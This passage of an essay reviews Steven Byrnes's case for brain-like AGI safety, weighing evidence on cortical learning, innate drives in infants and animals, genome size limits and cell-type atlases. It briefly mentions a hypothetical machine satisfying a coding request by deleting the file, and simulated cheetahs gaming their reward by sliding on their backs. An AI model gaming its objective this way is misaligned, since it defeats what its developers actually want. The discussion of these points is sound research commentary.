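Another objection is that knowing how the cortex learns might help people give a machine good values. Byrnes wrote in his series that the details of the brain's learning algorithms were not particularly relevant to AGI safety. A reader disagreed in a forum comment, arguing that babies develop their basic goals as their brains learn from experience, and that a network given the same experiences might develop different goals if it learned by a different rule.

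Most artificial networks learn by some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every connection strength to reduce the network's errors. The brain may learn in a similar way, or in a way so different that it arrives at structures gradient descent would almost never find. In the second case, the reader argued, training human-like motives into an ordinary network could be nearly impossible, and safety researchers would want to know that early.

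Byrnes answered that such work belongs to what he calls "Endgame Safety", safety research that is possible only in the last moments before powerful AGI or after it arrives. He expects that once researchers understand the brain's learning rules in detail, hundreds of groups will be close to building dangerous machines. Hurrying to that point to start the endgame research would gain nothing, he argues, because the endgame will come anyway. He compares hurrying to having every safety researcher hibernate for some years and then resume work, when they could have spent those years on problems that are already open.

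The reader replied that the fine details weren't necessary, and that just knowing whether the brain uses some variant of gradient descent would help with work already under way. Byrnes's answer doesn't fully address this point. Such a broad fact would also help builders know where to look for the algorithm, but it would fall well short of a working design.

The objection is also a problem for the plan to study drives first. If values depend on both the drives and the learner, engineers who perfectly understood the circuits behind compassion might still get something unfamiliar when they attached a copy to a network that learns differently. They would then need at least a rough account of cortical learning before they could tell whether the copy would work. Byrnes thinks researchers already know enough about brain algorithms to make progress, and in his reply to George he wrote that further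 work on the cortex would basically not help with alignment at all. His claim to the forum reader was weaker, because he allowed that some safety work might need the details.

In a related argument for the kind of research George leads, Astera says that tools to monitor, interpret and steer intelligent systems require a deeper understanding of those systems. It also says that finding one brain-like approach to be much safer or riskier than others could redirect work worldwide. McCaleb told Forbes that people would have a better chance of understanding a system that works more like a brain.

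In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes responds to hopes of this kind by pointing to problems of scale and speed. Even if researchers could decipher one entry in a machine's model of the world, there would be millions more, and some might be impossible to describe, like the habits that make a salesperson charming. The machine would also keep learning, so its owners would have to keep pausing it to check again while a less careful competitor let its own run. He still supports the research as one part of a broader approach. Partly understanding the model might be enough to catch some dangerous plans, but it would not settle what the machine should want.

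### Language models may get there first

The last objection is that language models will overtake brain-inspired research. They might become generally capable themselves, or capable enough to invent whatever comes next. In reply to Byrnes, one forum commenter said he couldn't find an argument that ruled out a clunky language-model system, poorly suited to many purposes, that was still just good enough to develop a better design within another year or two.

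Byrnes had said he expected language models to level off before AI transformed the world, though he was less confident of this than LeCun or George. George compares today's leading AI companies to the builders of airships, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers, whose aeroplanes were at first worse than airships. Byrnes presented his argument as conditional on a future in which human researchers invent AGI and it isn't a language model. He thought many safety researchers gave this future a probability above 10 per cent, which was enough to make it worth planning for.

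He was still sceptical in his January 2026 revision. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* proposes testing whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and build it up over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help. He wrote that language models fell "wildly, comically short" of this. He argued that because they learn overwhelmingly by imitating people, they can't really work things out beyond what people have already done, whereas human societies created language and science from nothing.

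By December 2026, language models worked as agents, alone or in teams, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had also solved open problems in mathematics. The plateau that Byrnes expected had not appeared, and the new mathematics counts against his claim that imitation can't take a model beyond what people have done. But the test he set was running a company alone for years, which is a different kind of achievement from solving a well-defined problem.

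Language models that can discover new algorithms could bring brain-like AGI sooner by finding the cortical algorithm, or something equally good, well before human theorists would. They could also make that algorithm unnecessary, if companies can get everything they want from language models. In that case, the race between the two kinds of brain research would matter much less, because the first AGI wouldn't have a brain-like reward function.

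It has less bearing on which discovery comes first. If AI speeds up theory more than animal experiments, cortical learning will probably be understood first. Language models could also help people design reward functions, but those people would have to test whether the resulting machine still behaved well once it became more capable than they were.

Having a well-behaved language model invent the learner wouldn't by itself solve that problem. If a programmer asks a language model to make sure a file has no memory leaks, it will usually fix the code, even though deleting everything in the file would technically satisfy the request. Byrnes thinks language models get this common sense from imitating people, and that a machine that learns mainly from rewards wouldn't have it. Even if a language model designed such a machine, the machine would still need a reward function that made it care about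 people. The company running the language model could tell it to work on the reward function first, or could ask it for the most capable learner possible.

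## The view that the cortex needs innate help to become capable

Byrnes expects a machine with the cortical learning algorithm to become generally intelligent once its builders add a few simple drives. If the cortex needs much more innate help than that, someone who had only the algorithm would get a slow or useless learner, and would have to wait for neuroscientists to describe the rest before building AGI. That would shorten the time between AGI becoming possible and neuroscientists understanding the innate drive circuits.

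People who think the cortex needs innate help disagree about how much. Some believe that evolution built specialised knowledge into the cortex itself. Others believe only that something has to direct the cortex towards the right things to learn.

### Evolved knowledge in the cortex

Evolutionary psychologists such as Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby think the mind contains many specialised systems, each shaped by natural selection to solve a problem our ancestors often faced, such as recognising relatives or catching cheats. They argue partly that any set of experiences fits endless generalisations, so a learner with no expectations has no reason to prefer the useful ones. They also argue that some facts never show up clearly in one person's experience. For example, nobody learns by trial and error that children whose parents are siblings are more often unhealthy, because the harm appears a generation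 later and only as a tendency. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that a drive to avoid incest needs an inborn way of identifying siblings.

Byrnes can accept that example, since he thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem have their own detectors. He disagrees about whether the cortex has them too. Cosmides's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Most people fail when the rule is abstract, but they do much better when it describes a bargain and breaking it would mean cheating. This could reflect an evolved system for catching cheats, but it could also reflect learning, since the people tested have had years of practice with bargains.

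Tenenbaum, who builds computer models of thought, points out that a child can often learn a new word from a few examples. His models can do something similar if they start with structured assumptions about objects, causes and other people's goals. He and his colleagues have also argued that a learner can pick up very general assumptions quickly from experience, so his view leaves some room for learning.

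Another version of the idea borrows from machine learning. Developers often train a network on one task and then adapt it to another, which takes much less data than starting with random connections. People who describe evolution as "pretraining" think the genome gives the cortex a similar head start, so that it can produce useful behaviour from birth. (The neuroscientist Tony Zador's critique of pure learning makes a related case from the size of the genome.)

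Byrnes replies that animals seem to keep innate reactions and learned ones apart. In *Two subsystems*, he cites a 2010 study of the worm *C. elegans*, which has one pathway for learning about smells and another for innate responses to them. If evolution worked like pretraining, he would expect a single pathway that starts with genetic settings and then changes with experience. He admits he is no expert on the worm and doesn't know how far its learning pathway starts from scratch.

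The wiring of the cortex also gives him some support. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the same kinds of cell and patterns of connection recur across areas with very different jobs, despite some local specialisation. This makes it less likely that each evolved skill has its own machinery. It doesn't rule out evolved knowledge, though, because a trained network and an untrained one can have the same layout and differ only in connection strength.

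If the nativists are right, the learning algorithm is only a small part of what makes a cortex capable. Neuroscientists would have to work out the rest skill by skill, as they are doing with the hypothalamus. But AI developers might not need to copy what evolution built in. One reader of *Two subsystems* suggested attaching a steering subsystem to an already trained model. Even with inborn knowledge of objects, places, grammar and cheating, a machine might still not care about anyone.

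### Faces in the first hour

On the milder view, the cortex needs only a few innate teaching signals. Marblestone writes in *Asterisk* that evolution built a teacher as well as a learner. He points out that survival and reproduction come too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution had to provide more immediate rewards for things like play and exploration.

Newborns' interest in faces is a well-studied example. *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) describes an experiment with 24 babies who were 37 minutes old on average. An experimenter held each baby on her lap and slowly moved a white, head-shaped board across its view. One board had a face on it, one had the same features scrambled, and one was blank. The experimenter could see only the boards' identical backs, so she didn't know which one she was showing. The babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, the scrambled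 face for 40 and the blank for 21. Most of the extra tracking therefore came from seeing any pattern at all, and the correct arrangement added another 8 degrees.

The preference soon fades. At about four weeks, babies in a slowly rotating chair still turned further to keep a face in view than a scrambled face, but by about six weeks they didn't. When researchers instead measured how long babies looked at pictures straight ahead of them, five-week-olds showed no preference for faces and ten-week-olds did. Morton and Johnson concluded that babies have two mechanisms. One is a crude inborn template, perhaps no more than three dark blobs where the eyes and mouth should be, which turns the baby towards faces and so provides plenty of examples for the second mechanism. The second learns what faces look like and begins to control where the baby looks at about two months.

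An alternative explanation is that newborns look at whatever suits their blurry eyesight, such as large shapes with high contrast. In 1987 Kleiner tested this on 48 babies with an average age of 1.7 days. She made a picture with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as a drawn face, but arranged as a lattice. The babies spent 69 per cent of the time looking at the face, which eyesight alone can't easily explain. Eyesight also matters, though. Morton and Johnson report that a checkerboard designed to suit newborns' vision attracted them far more than the face did.

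Most other tests have also found the preference. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, repeated the experiment in a second maternity hospital and found that both the features and their arrangement seemed to matter. Macmillan's *Newborns' preference for faces*, a page from a psychology textbook, cites a study of Canadian babies who showed the preference at an average age of 53 minutes. But Easterbrook and colleagues (1999), in *Faceness or complexity*, failed to reproduce it when they showed 33 newborns the same features in different arrangements.

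Turati and colleagues (2002) traced newborns' preference for faces to a simpler preference for patterns with more elements in the upper half than the lower half. That preference would still lead a baby to faces most of the time.

Babies seem unlikely to have learned the preference in under an hour. In one group aged 20 to 126 minutes, the older babies showed no stronger preference than the younger ones. *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* mentions a claim that even fetuses respond more to face-like patterns, but adds that other researchers have questioned the methods.

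The experiments give good evidence that the preference is innate, but they don't show that anyone needs it to become capable. Children who are born blind never see a face, yet many learn to talk and grow up with ordinary intelligence. Voices and touch may serve the same purpose for them, so their case shows only that no single visual cue is essential.

### From movement to hands and gaze

A simple cue can teach a learner about much more than the cue itself. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) wanted to explain how babies learn to recognise hands, which change shape constantly and rarely stand out in a scene. They showed a program about 65 minutes of video of people moving around and handling objects, with no labels showing where the hands were. The program had a built-in detector for "mover" events, in which something moves up to a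 stationary object, touches it and makes it move or change. It divided each frame into small squares and looked for a square where movement entered, stayed briefly and left, changing the square's appearance.

About 65 per cent of the image patches this detector picked out showed hands. The team also tried choosing patches that stood out visually, patches that looked like objects, and patches that were typical of pictures of people. With each of these methods, fewer than 2 per cent showed hands.

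The program then trained itself on the mover patches. At first, 97 per cent of what it labelled as hands were hands, but it found only 2 per cent of the hands in the videos, mostly ones that were grasping something. To find more, it followed each hand for up to two seconds as the hand changed shape, and learned where hands usually are relative to the face and arms. After three rounds of this, it did nearly as well as a program that people had trained with labelled examples.

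Ullman and colleagues used the same cue to teach the program where people are looking. People tend to look at an object as they reach for it, so the program treated the person's face in each mover event it detected as turned towards the point of contact. After training on videos of seven people, it could estimate the gaze of an eighth almost as accurately as two human observers. Marblestone points out that following someone's gaze lets a child pay attention to the same thing, which helps the child to imitate people and understand what they are thinking.

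Besides the mover detector, the program's designers gave it a working face detector and an existing method for relating hands to other parts of the body. The methods it outperformed are now at least 14 years old. The program's success shows that a mover cue can be enough to start this chain of learning, not that babies rely on one. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether babies are born with the cue or learn it early.

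The model still shows how simple innate help could be. A programmer can write a mover detector without knowing anything about the brainstem. If the cortex needs only cues like this, somebody could build a capable machine without waiting for neuroscientists to map them.

### Attention to speech

Language is a harder case, because every human society has it and no other species does. Pinker attributes this to machinery that evolved for grammar. Reynolds (2026), in *An attentional-bias account of language emergence*, argues that evolution changed "what we notice, not what we compute". On his account, babies are born with a strong tendency to treat speech addressed to them, with its eye contact and sing-song rhythm, as reliable evidence about the world. The same tendency makes them copy the sounds they hear, and they acquire the rest of language through general-purpose learning. He compares language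 to the way some blind people learn to navigate by the echoes of their clicks, a complex skill for which humans didn't evolve special machinery.

*Exploring variation in infants' preference for infant-directed speech* (2026) notes that large studies across many laboratories have confirmed that babies prefer this kind of speech, mostly with babies in North America and Europe. But not every early preference is innate. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes calculates that a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, which is a lot of time to learn that people who speak in a sing-song voice are worth listening to.

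Reynolds's theory is still only an argument. He proposes to test it with an experiment on newborns' preferences, measurements of their brain activity, and a computer simulation that varies the strength of the bias to see whether language still develops. The theory isn't fully independent support for Byrnes, since the two cite each other.

Language models have shown that a learner can master grammar without an innate interest in speech. However, they train on far more words than a child hears, and their developers choose the text. This selection largely fills the role that Reynolds thinks attention plays in babies. A robot that had to pick out speech from traffic noise and dripping taps might need some innate bias toward speech.

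### Curiosity

In machine learning, the standard example of why curiosity helps is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring any points. A DeepMind program that learned to play many other Atari games well by 2015 scored zero on it, because pressing buttons at random almost never led to a reward. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI gave a program an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, and it beat the average human score.

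Rewards like this can also go wrong. A program that seeks out whatever it can't predict may stop exploring when it finds a television showing random pictures, because it can never predict the next one. This supports Byrnes's guess that curiosity alone wouldn't be enough.

Animals seem to value information too. In 2026 Jennifer Bussell and colleagues at Columbia University let mice choose whether to find out in advance if they would get water. Knowing did not change how much they would get. *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) reports that the mice would even give up some of the reward to find out.

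*Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that about 20 per cent of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps with decisions, behaved differently when the mice expected information. The team could separate this pattern from the one that reflected how much water the mice expected.

It isn't clear that the mice were curious in the ordinary sense. They may have disliked uncertainty, since they chose information more often when they had to wait longer for the water. They may also have enjoyed looking forward to a drink. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* describes a similar experiment in which rats pursued good news more readily than bad news, although both were equally informative. An animal that only wanted knowledge would have no reason to prefer good news.

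*To know or not to know?* cites evidence from humans and macaques that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal the value of information as well as that of food and water. This fits Byrnes's view of curiosity as an innate reward.

The cortex may still be involved in curiosity. People and many other mammals and birds will choose information they can't use, according to *Do goldfish like to be informed?*. *Dynamic salience* reports that goldfish don't, perhaps because this kind of curiosity depends on the cortex-like structure that is much more developed in land vertebrates.

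One reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from the organisation of the cortex and its neighbours rather than from the hypothalamus and brainstem. He answered that signals from the cortex certainly feed into the brainstem's calculation of rewards, and that assigning the connecting circuit to one side or the other is somewhat arbitrary. Curiosity's source makes little difference to someone building an AI, because either curiosity comes with the learning algorithm or a programmer can add a reward for novelty, as the team at OpenAI did.

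### Shared intentions and missing social drives

None of these forms of help includes compassion. Byrnes would have a bigger problem if general intelligence required social motives. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares young children with other apes, has made one of the best-known arguments that it does.

Tomasello thinks human thought depends on shared intentionality, the ability and the wish to form joint goals with other people and to pay attention to things together. He traces it to ancestors who had to cooperate to find food. Around their first birthday, babies start pointing at things just to share their interest or to help an adult find something, which chimpanzees rarely do. In his view, children learn words, customs and eventually ways of reasoning through exchanges like these.

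In 2007 Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to more than a hundred chimpanzees and about as many children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but much better on tests of learning from others and understanding their intentions. Other research shows that babies learn language better from someone who responds to them. For example, Patricia Kuhl's team found in 2003 that American babies who heard a live Mandarin speaker learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds, while those who heard recordings did not.

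These results fit Tomasello's theory but don't prove it. Children and chimpanzees also differ in brain size and upbringing, and a live speaker may teach better because babies pay more attention to one. Even if human thought requires a wish to share attention, that wish isn't the same as compassion. A con artist also has to know what other people are looking at and what they want. Tomasello sees helping and sharing as closely related, so it matters whether a person can have one without the other.

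Byrnes thinks people can understand social concepts without having typical social instincts, and his main evidence is the high-functioning sociopaths he has known. He says they can correctly answer questions about honour and justice but aren't motivated by either. He also cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which describes attempts to teach psychopaths empathy. They only got better at faking it, and one of the teachers said the staff had accidentally created a "finishing school". Byrnes also guesses that people with typical social instincts are slightly underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists.

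A couple of personal acquaintances are weak evidence for a claim about all minds. Byrnes also chose people who function well, which would exclude anyone whose missing drive had kept them from learning to talk or plan. He also mentions people with autism, but some autistic people speak very little or have an intellectual disability, and researchers haven't settled whether paying less attention to other people as infants contributes to this.

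Patient SM is a weaker example than she seems. Her disease probably destroyed her amygdala gradually during childhood, so she may have had a working one as a baby. Byrnes also counts the amygdala as part of the learning subsystem, so by his account her innate drive circuits may be intact.

Byrnes thinks everyone, including these people, has the same drive circuits at different strengths, and that some drives can be so weak that they are effectively absent. A drive too weak to make someone kind as an adult might still be strong enough to interest a baby in people, so these examples can't show that a child would become intelligent without any such interest, or without parents who talked to it.

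Tomasello's argument may also apply to humanity as a whole but not to each new learner. People may have needed to cooperate to create language and science, but a machine could learn both from what they wrote. Byrnes can't rely on this reply too heavily, because he criticizes language models for learning mainly by imitation. The societies that created language and science consisted mostly of people with ordinary social drives, and nobody knows whether a society of sociopaths could have done the same. Machines might cooperate for other reasons, for example if their programmers rewarded them as a team.

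### How much a builder would have to add

Byrnes responds to those who think the cortex needs a lot of help by arguing that the necessary drives are probably few and easy to code. Researchers have already published ways to reward curiosity. To make a machine pay attention to speech, a programmer would need only a classifier that can tell whether a sound is human language, which Byrnes calls "trivial with today's tools". The classifier wouldn't have to be perfectly accurate. The research on faces, hands and novelty mostly supports him, because the cues it has identified are simple.

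Another possible requirement is that the hypothalamus and brainstem help organise the learning subsystem by sending particular rewards, error signals and settings to particular parts of it. Byrnes discusses this in one paragraph, which he calls unhelpfully vague, and says there may be other requirements he hasn't thought of. Marblestone notes that even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its learning centre. Nobody has shown that a human cortex needs hundreds of separate signals at the right times, but if it does, builders might spend years looking for a combination that works, or need a detailed map of the brainstem.

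Researchers could help settle this by putting the same learning algorithm into four robots that live among people. One robot would have no innate drives, one only curiosity, and one both curiosity and an interest in faces and speech. The fourth would also get a reward for sharing attention with someone. The robots would have to choose where to look themselves. Video from a camera on a child's head wouldn't be a fair test, because the child's interests have already determined what the camera recorded.

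After equal amounts of experience, the researchers would test each robot's language, planning and understanding of other people, and whether it gives up rewards to help someone. If only the fourth robot became capable, Byrnes would be wrong about which drives are necessary, and builders would need to understand at least one social drive. If the third became as capable as the fourth but never helped anyone at its own expense, that would be strong evidence for his view.

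Researchers could try small versions of this now, including the simulation that Reynolds proposes. But if today's algorithms failed, the cause might be a poor learning algorithm rather than a missing drive. The full experiment would require a learning algorithm as good as the cortex's, and by then other people might be able to use that algorithm to build AGI.

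## How simple cortical learning is: the genome's limit and the cell-type atlases

Byrnes expects theorists to find the cortical learning algorithm fairly soon, partly because he thinks it is simple. Until someone finds it, we can only check its simplicity indirectly. The size of the genome limits how much information about the brain evolution can have encoded, and recent catalogues of brain cells show which regions evolved many specialised cell types.

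### A wiring list that doesn't fit

DNA has four letters, so each one carries 2 bits of information. Khan and Venkatesan (2024), in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, put the human genome at about 3.2 billion letters (base pairs), or 6.4 billion bits (800 megabytes). They put the human brain at about 86 billion neurons joined by 100 trillion synapses.

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. Identifying each synapse's target among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a list of 10^14 synapses would need 10^14 × 36 = 3.6 × 10^15 bits. That is over 500,000 times what the genome can hold, even if it encoded nothing else.

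The ratio changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Bits needed | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 synapses, any neuron as the target (36 bits each) | 3.6 × 10^15 | about 560,000 |
| 10^15 synapses, any neuron as the target (36 bits each) | 3.6 × 10^16 | about 5.6 million |
| 10^14 synapses, target among the nearest million neurons (20 bits each) | 2 × 10^15 | about 310,000 |
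| 10^14 synapses, 1 bit each | 10^14 | about 16,000 |

The last row uses the deliberately low figure from *Lost in translation*, and the list is still far too long to fit in the genome. A very small animal's genome can hold such a list. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection among them takes about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024).

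The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, not a list of its connections. Short rules can specify very large networks. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size.

The brain's rules could still be long. A thousand-line computer program takes about 320,000 bits, so the genome has room for 20,000 such programs. A learning algorithm that filled one per cent of the genome would be as long as 200 of them, and theorists might never work it out from first principles.

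The limit also applies to the whole brain, so we can't infer from it how evolution divided the genome's space between learning rules and innate drives. A circuit of 1,000 neurons with 100 synapses each would need about a million bits if the genome listed every connection. A tenth of the genome could hold more than 600 such circuits, which is roughly the number of special-purpose circuits Byrnes imagines in the hypothalamus and brainstem. But evolution could equally have used those bits for grammar or cheater detection in the cortex.

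### Zador's nativist reading

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) made nearly the same calculation and drew a nativist conclusion from it. He starts by observing that animals become competent early. A colt can walk within hours, a squirrel can jump between trees within months, and a spider is ready to hunt from birth. Neural networks at the time might need 10 million labelled examples to learn about images, more than a child could collect by asking a question every second for three months.

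Zador also gives an evolutionary reason to expect innate skill. If the adults are equally good, a species whose young perform at 98 per cent of the adult level from birth will outcompete one whose young start at 50 per cent and need a month to catch up, because more of its young survive and they breed sooner. Learning is an advantage only for things that change too quickly for evolution to track, such as where the fruit trees are.

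One of Zador's best examples is burrowing. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning algorithms. Since the genome can't list the connections, evolution must have compressed this knowledge into wiring rules. He calls this constraint the "genomic bottleneck" and suspects that it helps, because a small genome can encode general patterns but not every detail. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so the human genome could presumably have been larger.

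Byrnes objects in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* that Zador lumps the whole brain together and never considers that the cortex might differ from the brainstem. The objection is fair for most of Zador's examples. He cites spiders, which have no cortex, and the mouse's flight from a looming shape, which seems to depend on the midbrain. His cortical examples are weaker. They include an area that specialises in faces and the areas involved in language, which he describes as innate scaffolding that learning builds on. Byrnes allows for innate architecture too, so the two disagree less about the cortex than their conclusions suggest.

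Some of Zador's essay supports Byrnes's argument. Zador notes that the visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, and mentions the old idea that the neocortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. He also sees no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that mouse brains lack. If that's right, someone who understood the mouse's cortex would know most of what they needed to build a human-like one.

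His examples from AI are outdated. He wrote that neural networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, but they have since solved open problems in mathematics. But his question about how children learn from so little data still stands.

### Passing a skill through a small genome

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether innate skill can survive this much compression. They used a large neural network to represent the brain and much smaller ones to represent the genome. Every neuron in the large network had a binary label. A small network took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair wired up the large network.

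The team trained the large network on a task for a short time, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connections. They rebuilt the large network from the small one's output and started again. For the simplest task, recognising handwritten digits, they ran this cycle 500 times.

The digit network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and the networks that generated it had 1,973, a compression of 322 times. A freshly generated network got 94 per cent of new digits right with no further training. Guessing would have scored 10 per cent, and a fully trained network scored about 98. At a compression of 1,038 times, the score was 79 per cent. When the team shuffled the generated connections, performance fell to chance, so it depended on the specific wiring and not just on the general range of connection strengths.

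They had similar success with colour photographs of ten kinds of object. With 92-fold compression, the new network scored 76 per cent, against 89 per cent with full training. In the video game *BeamRider*, a network compressed 3,570-fold played almost perfectly from the start. The main result for a simulated running cheetah used only 4.9-fold compression. Cheetahs with uncompressed networks often learned to tumble or slide along on their backs, which earned as much reward as running, whereas those with compressed networks ran normally.

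The results gave less support to Zador's hope that a bottleneck would favour general knowledge. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one with random connections, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The photograph network did transfer to pictures of house numbers, and the compressed version helped as much as copying every connection. Most of the benefit came from the early layers, which detect simple features, and using only the last two layers made learning slower. On the original task, the generated networks started further along the same learning curve, but compression did not speed up learning.

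The handwritten-digit result shows that a small genome can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. The genome's size therefore can't prove that the cortex starts out useless, and Byrnes needs other evidence for that. The experiment doesn't show that the cortex starts out useful, either. The highest of these compressions was 3,570-fold, while a human brain would need compression of several hundred thousand-fold. However, Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Their method also wrote what each large network had learned back into its genome, which natural selection can't do directly.

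### Compressing the learning rule

A genome that builds a learner has to encode a rule for changing connections, and researchers have tried to compress that rule too. *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (Palm, Najarro and Risi, 2020) used Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. The networks began each trial with random connections and had to learn to control a simulated four-legged robot or racing car. An evolution-like search improved the rules between trials.

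Najarro and Risi had earlier given every connection its own rule with five adjustable numbers, so the "genome" was larger than the network it trained. Palm and colleagues made connections share rules instead, hoping to force the search to find more general ones. The shared rules failed almost completely. The robot travelled an average distance of 928 with individual rules and between −1 and 3 with shared ones, and the car's score fell from 674 to 6. A different search method raised the robot's distance with shared rules to 555, still well short of 928.

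Palm and colleagues blamed the search rather than the idea, because the search had to find good rules and decide which connections should use them, and it couldn't do either properly until it had done the other. In parallel work, Pedersen and Risi avoided this problem by starting with one rule per connection, then repeatedly merging similar rules and retraining. They ended up with far fewer rules, and their networks performed better in unfamiliar conditions.

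Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, saved space another way, by attaching the adjustable numbers to neurons instead of connections. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, this cuts the count from 40,000 to 800. Their networks navigated randomly generated mazes using information about only their immediate surroundings. In very difficult mazes, a network with 1,300 inherited numbers outperformed a standard memory network with more than 20,000.

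Evolution can also copy a working part instead of inventing a new one. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained a module of 20 to 80 neurons on a short memory task, such as telling whether the last two digits in a string of ones and zeros added up to an odd number. They then added identical copies of the module for longer strings, and a small network generated the connections between modules.

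The number of values this network had to learn hardly grew as the strings got longer, whereas training the connections directly required more values for every added module. With small modules, the generated connections also withstood random damage better than directly trained ones. Some of the small networks took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting values. Strings of digits are also very unlike anything an animal has to remember.

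These studies make it more plausible that a compact rule could govern a large learner. They also illustrate why finding one could take a long time. Palm and colleagues could inspect every number in their system and still couldn't get a small set of shared rules to work.

### Where the cell types are

Cell types provide better evidence about the division between learning and drives. Each cell uses only some of its genes, and researchers can see which ones by sequencing its RNA. They then group cells with similar patterns of gene use into clusters and treat each cluster as a type.

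In December 2023 several teams published maps of the whole mouse brain made in this way. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sorted about 4 million cells into 5,322 clusters, 98 per cent of them neuronal. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) found 4,998 clusters among nearly 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brain.

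The midbrain, not the cortex, had the most cell types of the 12 main brain regions that Langlieb and colleagues compared. The hypothalamus came next, followed by the pons and medulla, the lower parts of the brainstem. Most of the types that the team could locate were confined to a small area, with about 60 per cent appearing in three or fewer of the brain's fine subdivisions.

The number of cell types depends on how finely researchers split clusters. Yao and colleagues' scheme has 34 classes, 338 subclasses and 1,201 "supertypes" above its 5,322 clusters. *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* lists another atlas of the whole mouse brain with only 308 clusters. The ranking of regions by number of clusters is more reliable. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* compared the two large atlases and found that regions with many clusters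 in one usually had many in the other (a rank correlation of 0.91). The numbers of cells the teams sampled from each region were less closely correlated (0.71), so uneven sampling probably doesn't explain the pattern.

In 2023, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sampled more than 3 million nuclei from the brains of three human donors and divided them into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. They too found high diversity among the neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain.

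### Chen and Macosko's scaling argument

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who worked on the Langlieb atlas, think Byrnes's two subsystems explain this pattern. Their paper *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) plots the number of neuron types in each region of the mouse brain against its number of neurons. They describe the relationship as a power law, in which the number of types is proportional to the number of neurons raised to some exponent. A region with ten times as many neurons has twice as many types if the exponent is 0.3, and about 16 times as many if it is 1.2.

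Chen and Macosko say the exponent is below one in the learning subsystem and above one in the steering subsystem, but they give no values in the text. They argue that evolution enlarges the cortex, striatum and cerebellum by making more copies of the same parts, as an engineer adds units to a neural network without rewriting the training code. This would explain how the human cortex could grow so much in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

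They argue that the steering subsystem has to handle many unrelated problems. Swallowing alone requires a circuit that controls dozens of muscles in sequence while tracking breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. Little of that circuit would help with keeping warm, so new cell types have to evolve for each job.

This argument explains an exponent of about one better than an exponent above one. If each new job needs its own neurons and its own cell types, doubling the jobs should double both. An exponent above one would mean that larger steering regions have fewer neurons per type, and we have no reason to expect that from jobs like swallowing or keeping warm. But Byrnes's theory requires only a large difference between the two subsystems, and the atlases seem to show one.

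The review isn't independent support for Byrnes's theory. Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the subsystem idea and thank him for help with the writing, and they also thank Marblestone. The review's explanation depends on Byrnes's theory, although the measurements it explains do not.

Yao and colleagues write that the upper part of the mouse brain, which includes the cortex, has fewer but very different cell types, while the lower part has more types that are more closely related. Chen and Macosko, by contrast, call the cells of the hypothalamus and brainstem "highly discrete" and "bespoke". If many of those cells are variations on a common plan, what researchers learn about one circuit may apply to its neighbours, and the mapping could go faster than Byrnes expects.

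### What cell types can reveal about algorithms

Cell types matter for innate wiring because a growing nerve fibre can find its target by recognising molecules on the target's surface. In the experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues, each digit in a neuron's label stood for such a molecule, and ten digits were enough to tell 1,024 neurons apart. If thousands of neurons in the cortex carry the same label, the genome has few ways to give one of them a connection that its neighbours don't have. That makes a detailed innate circuit, such as one for detecting cheats, harder to build in the cortex than in the hypothalamus.

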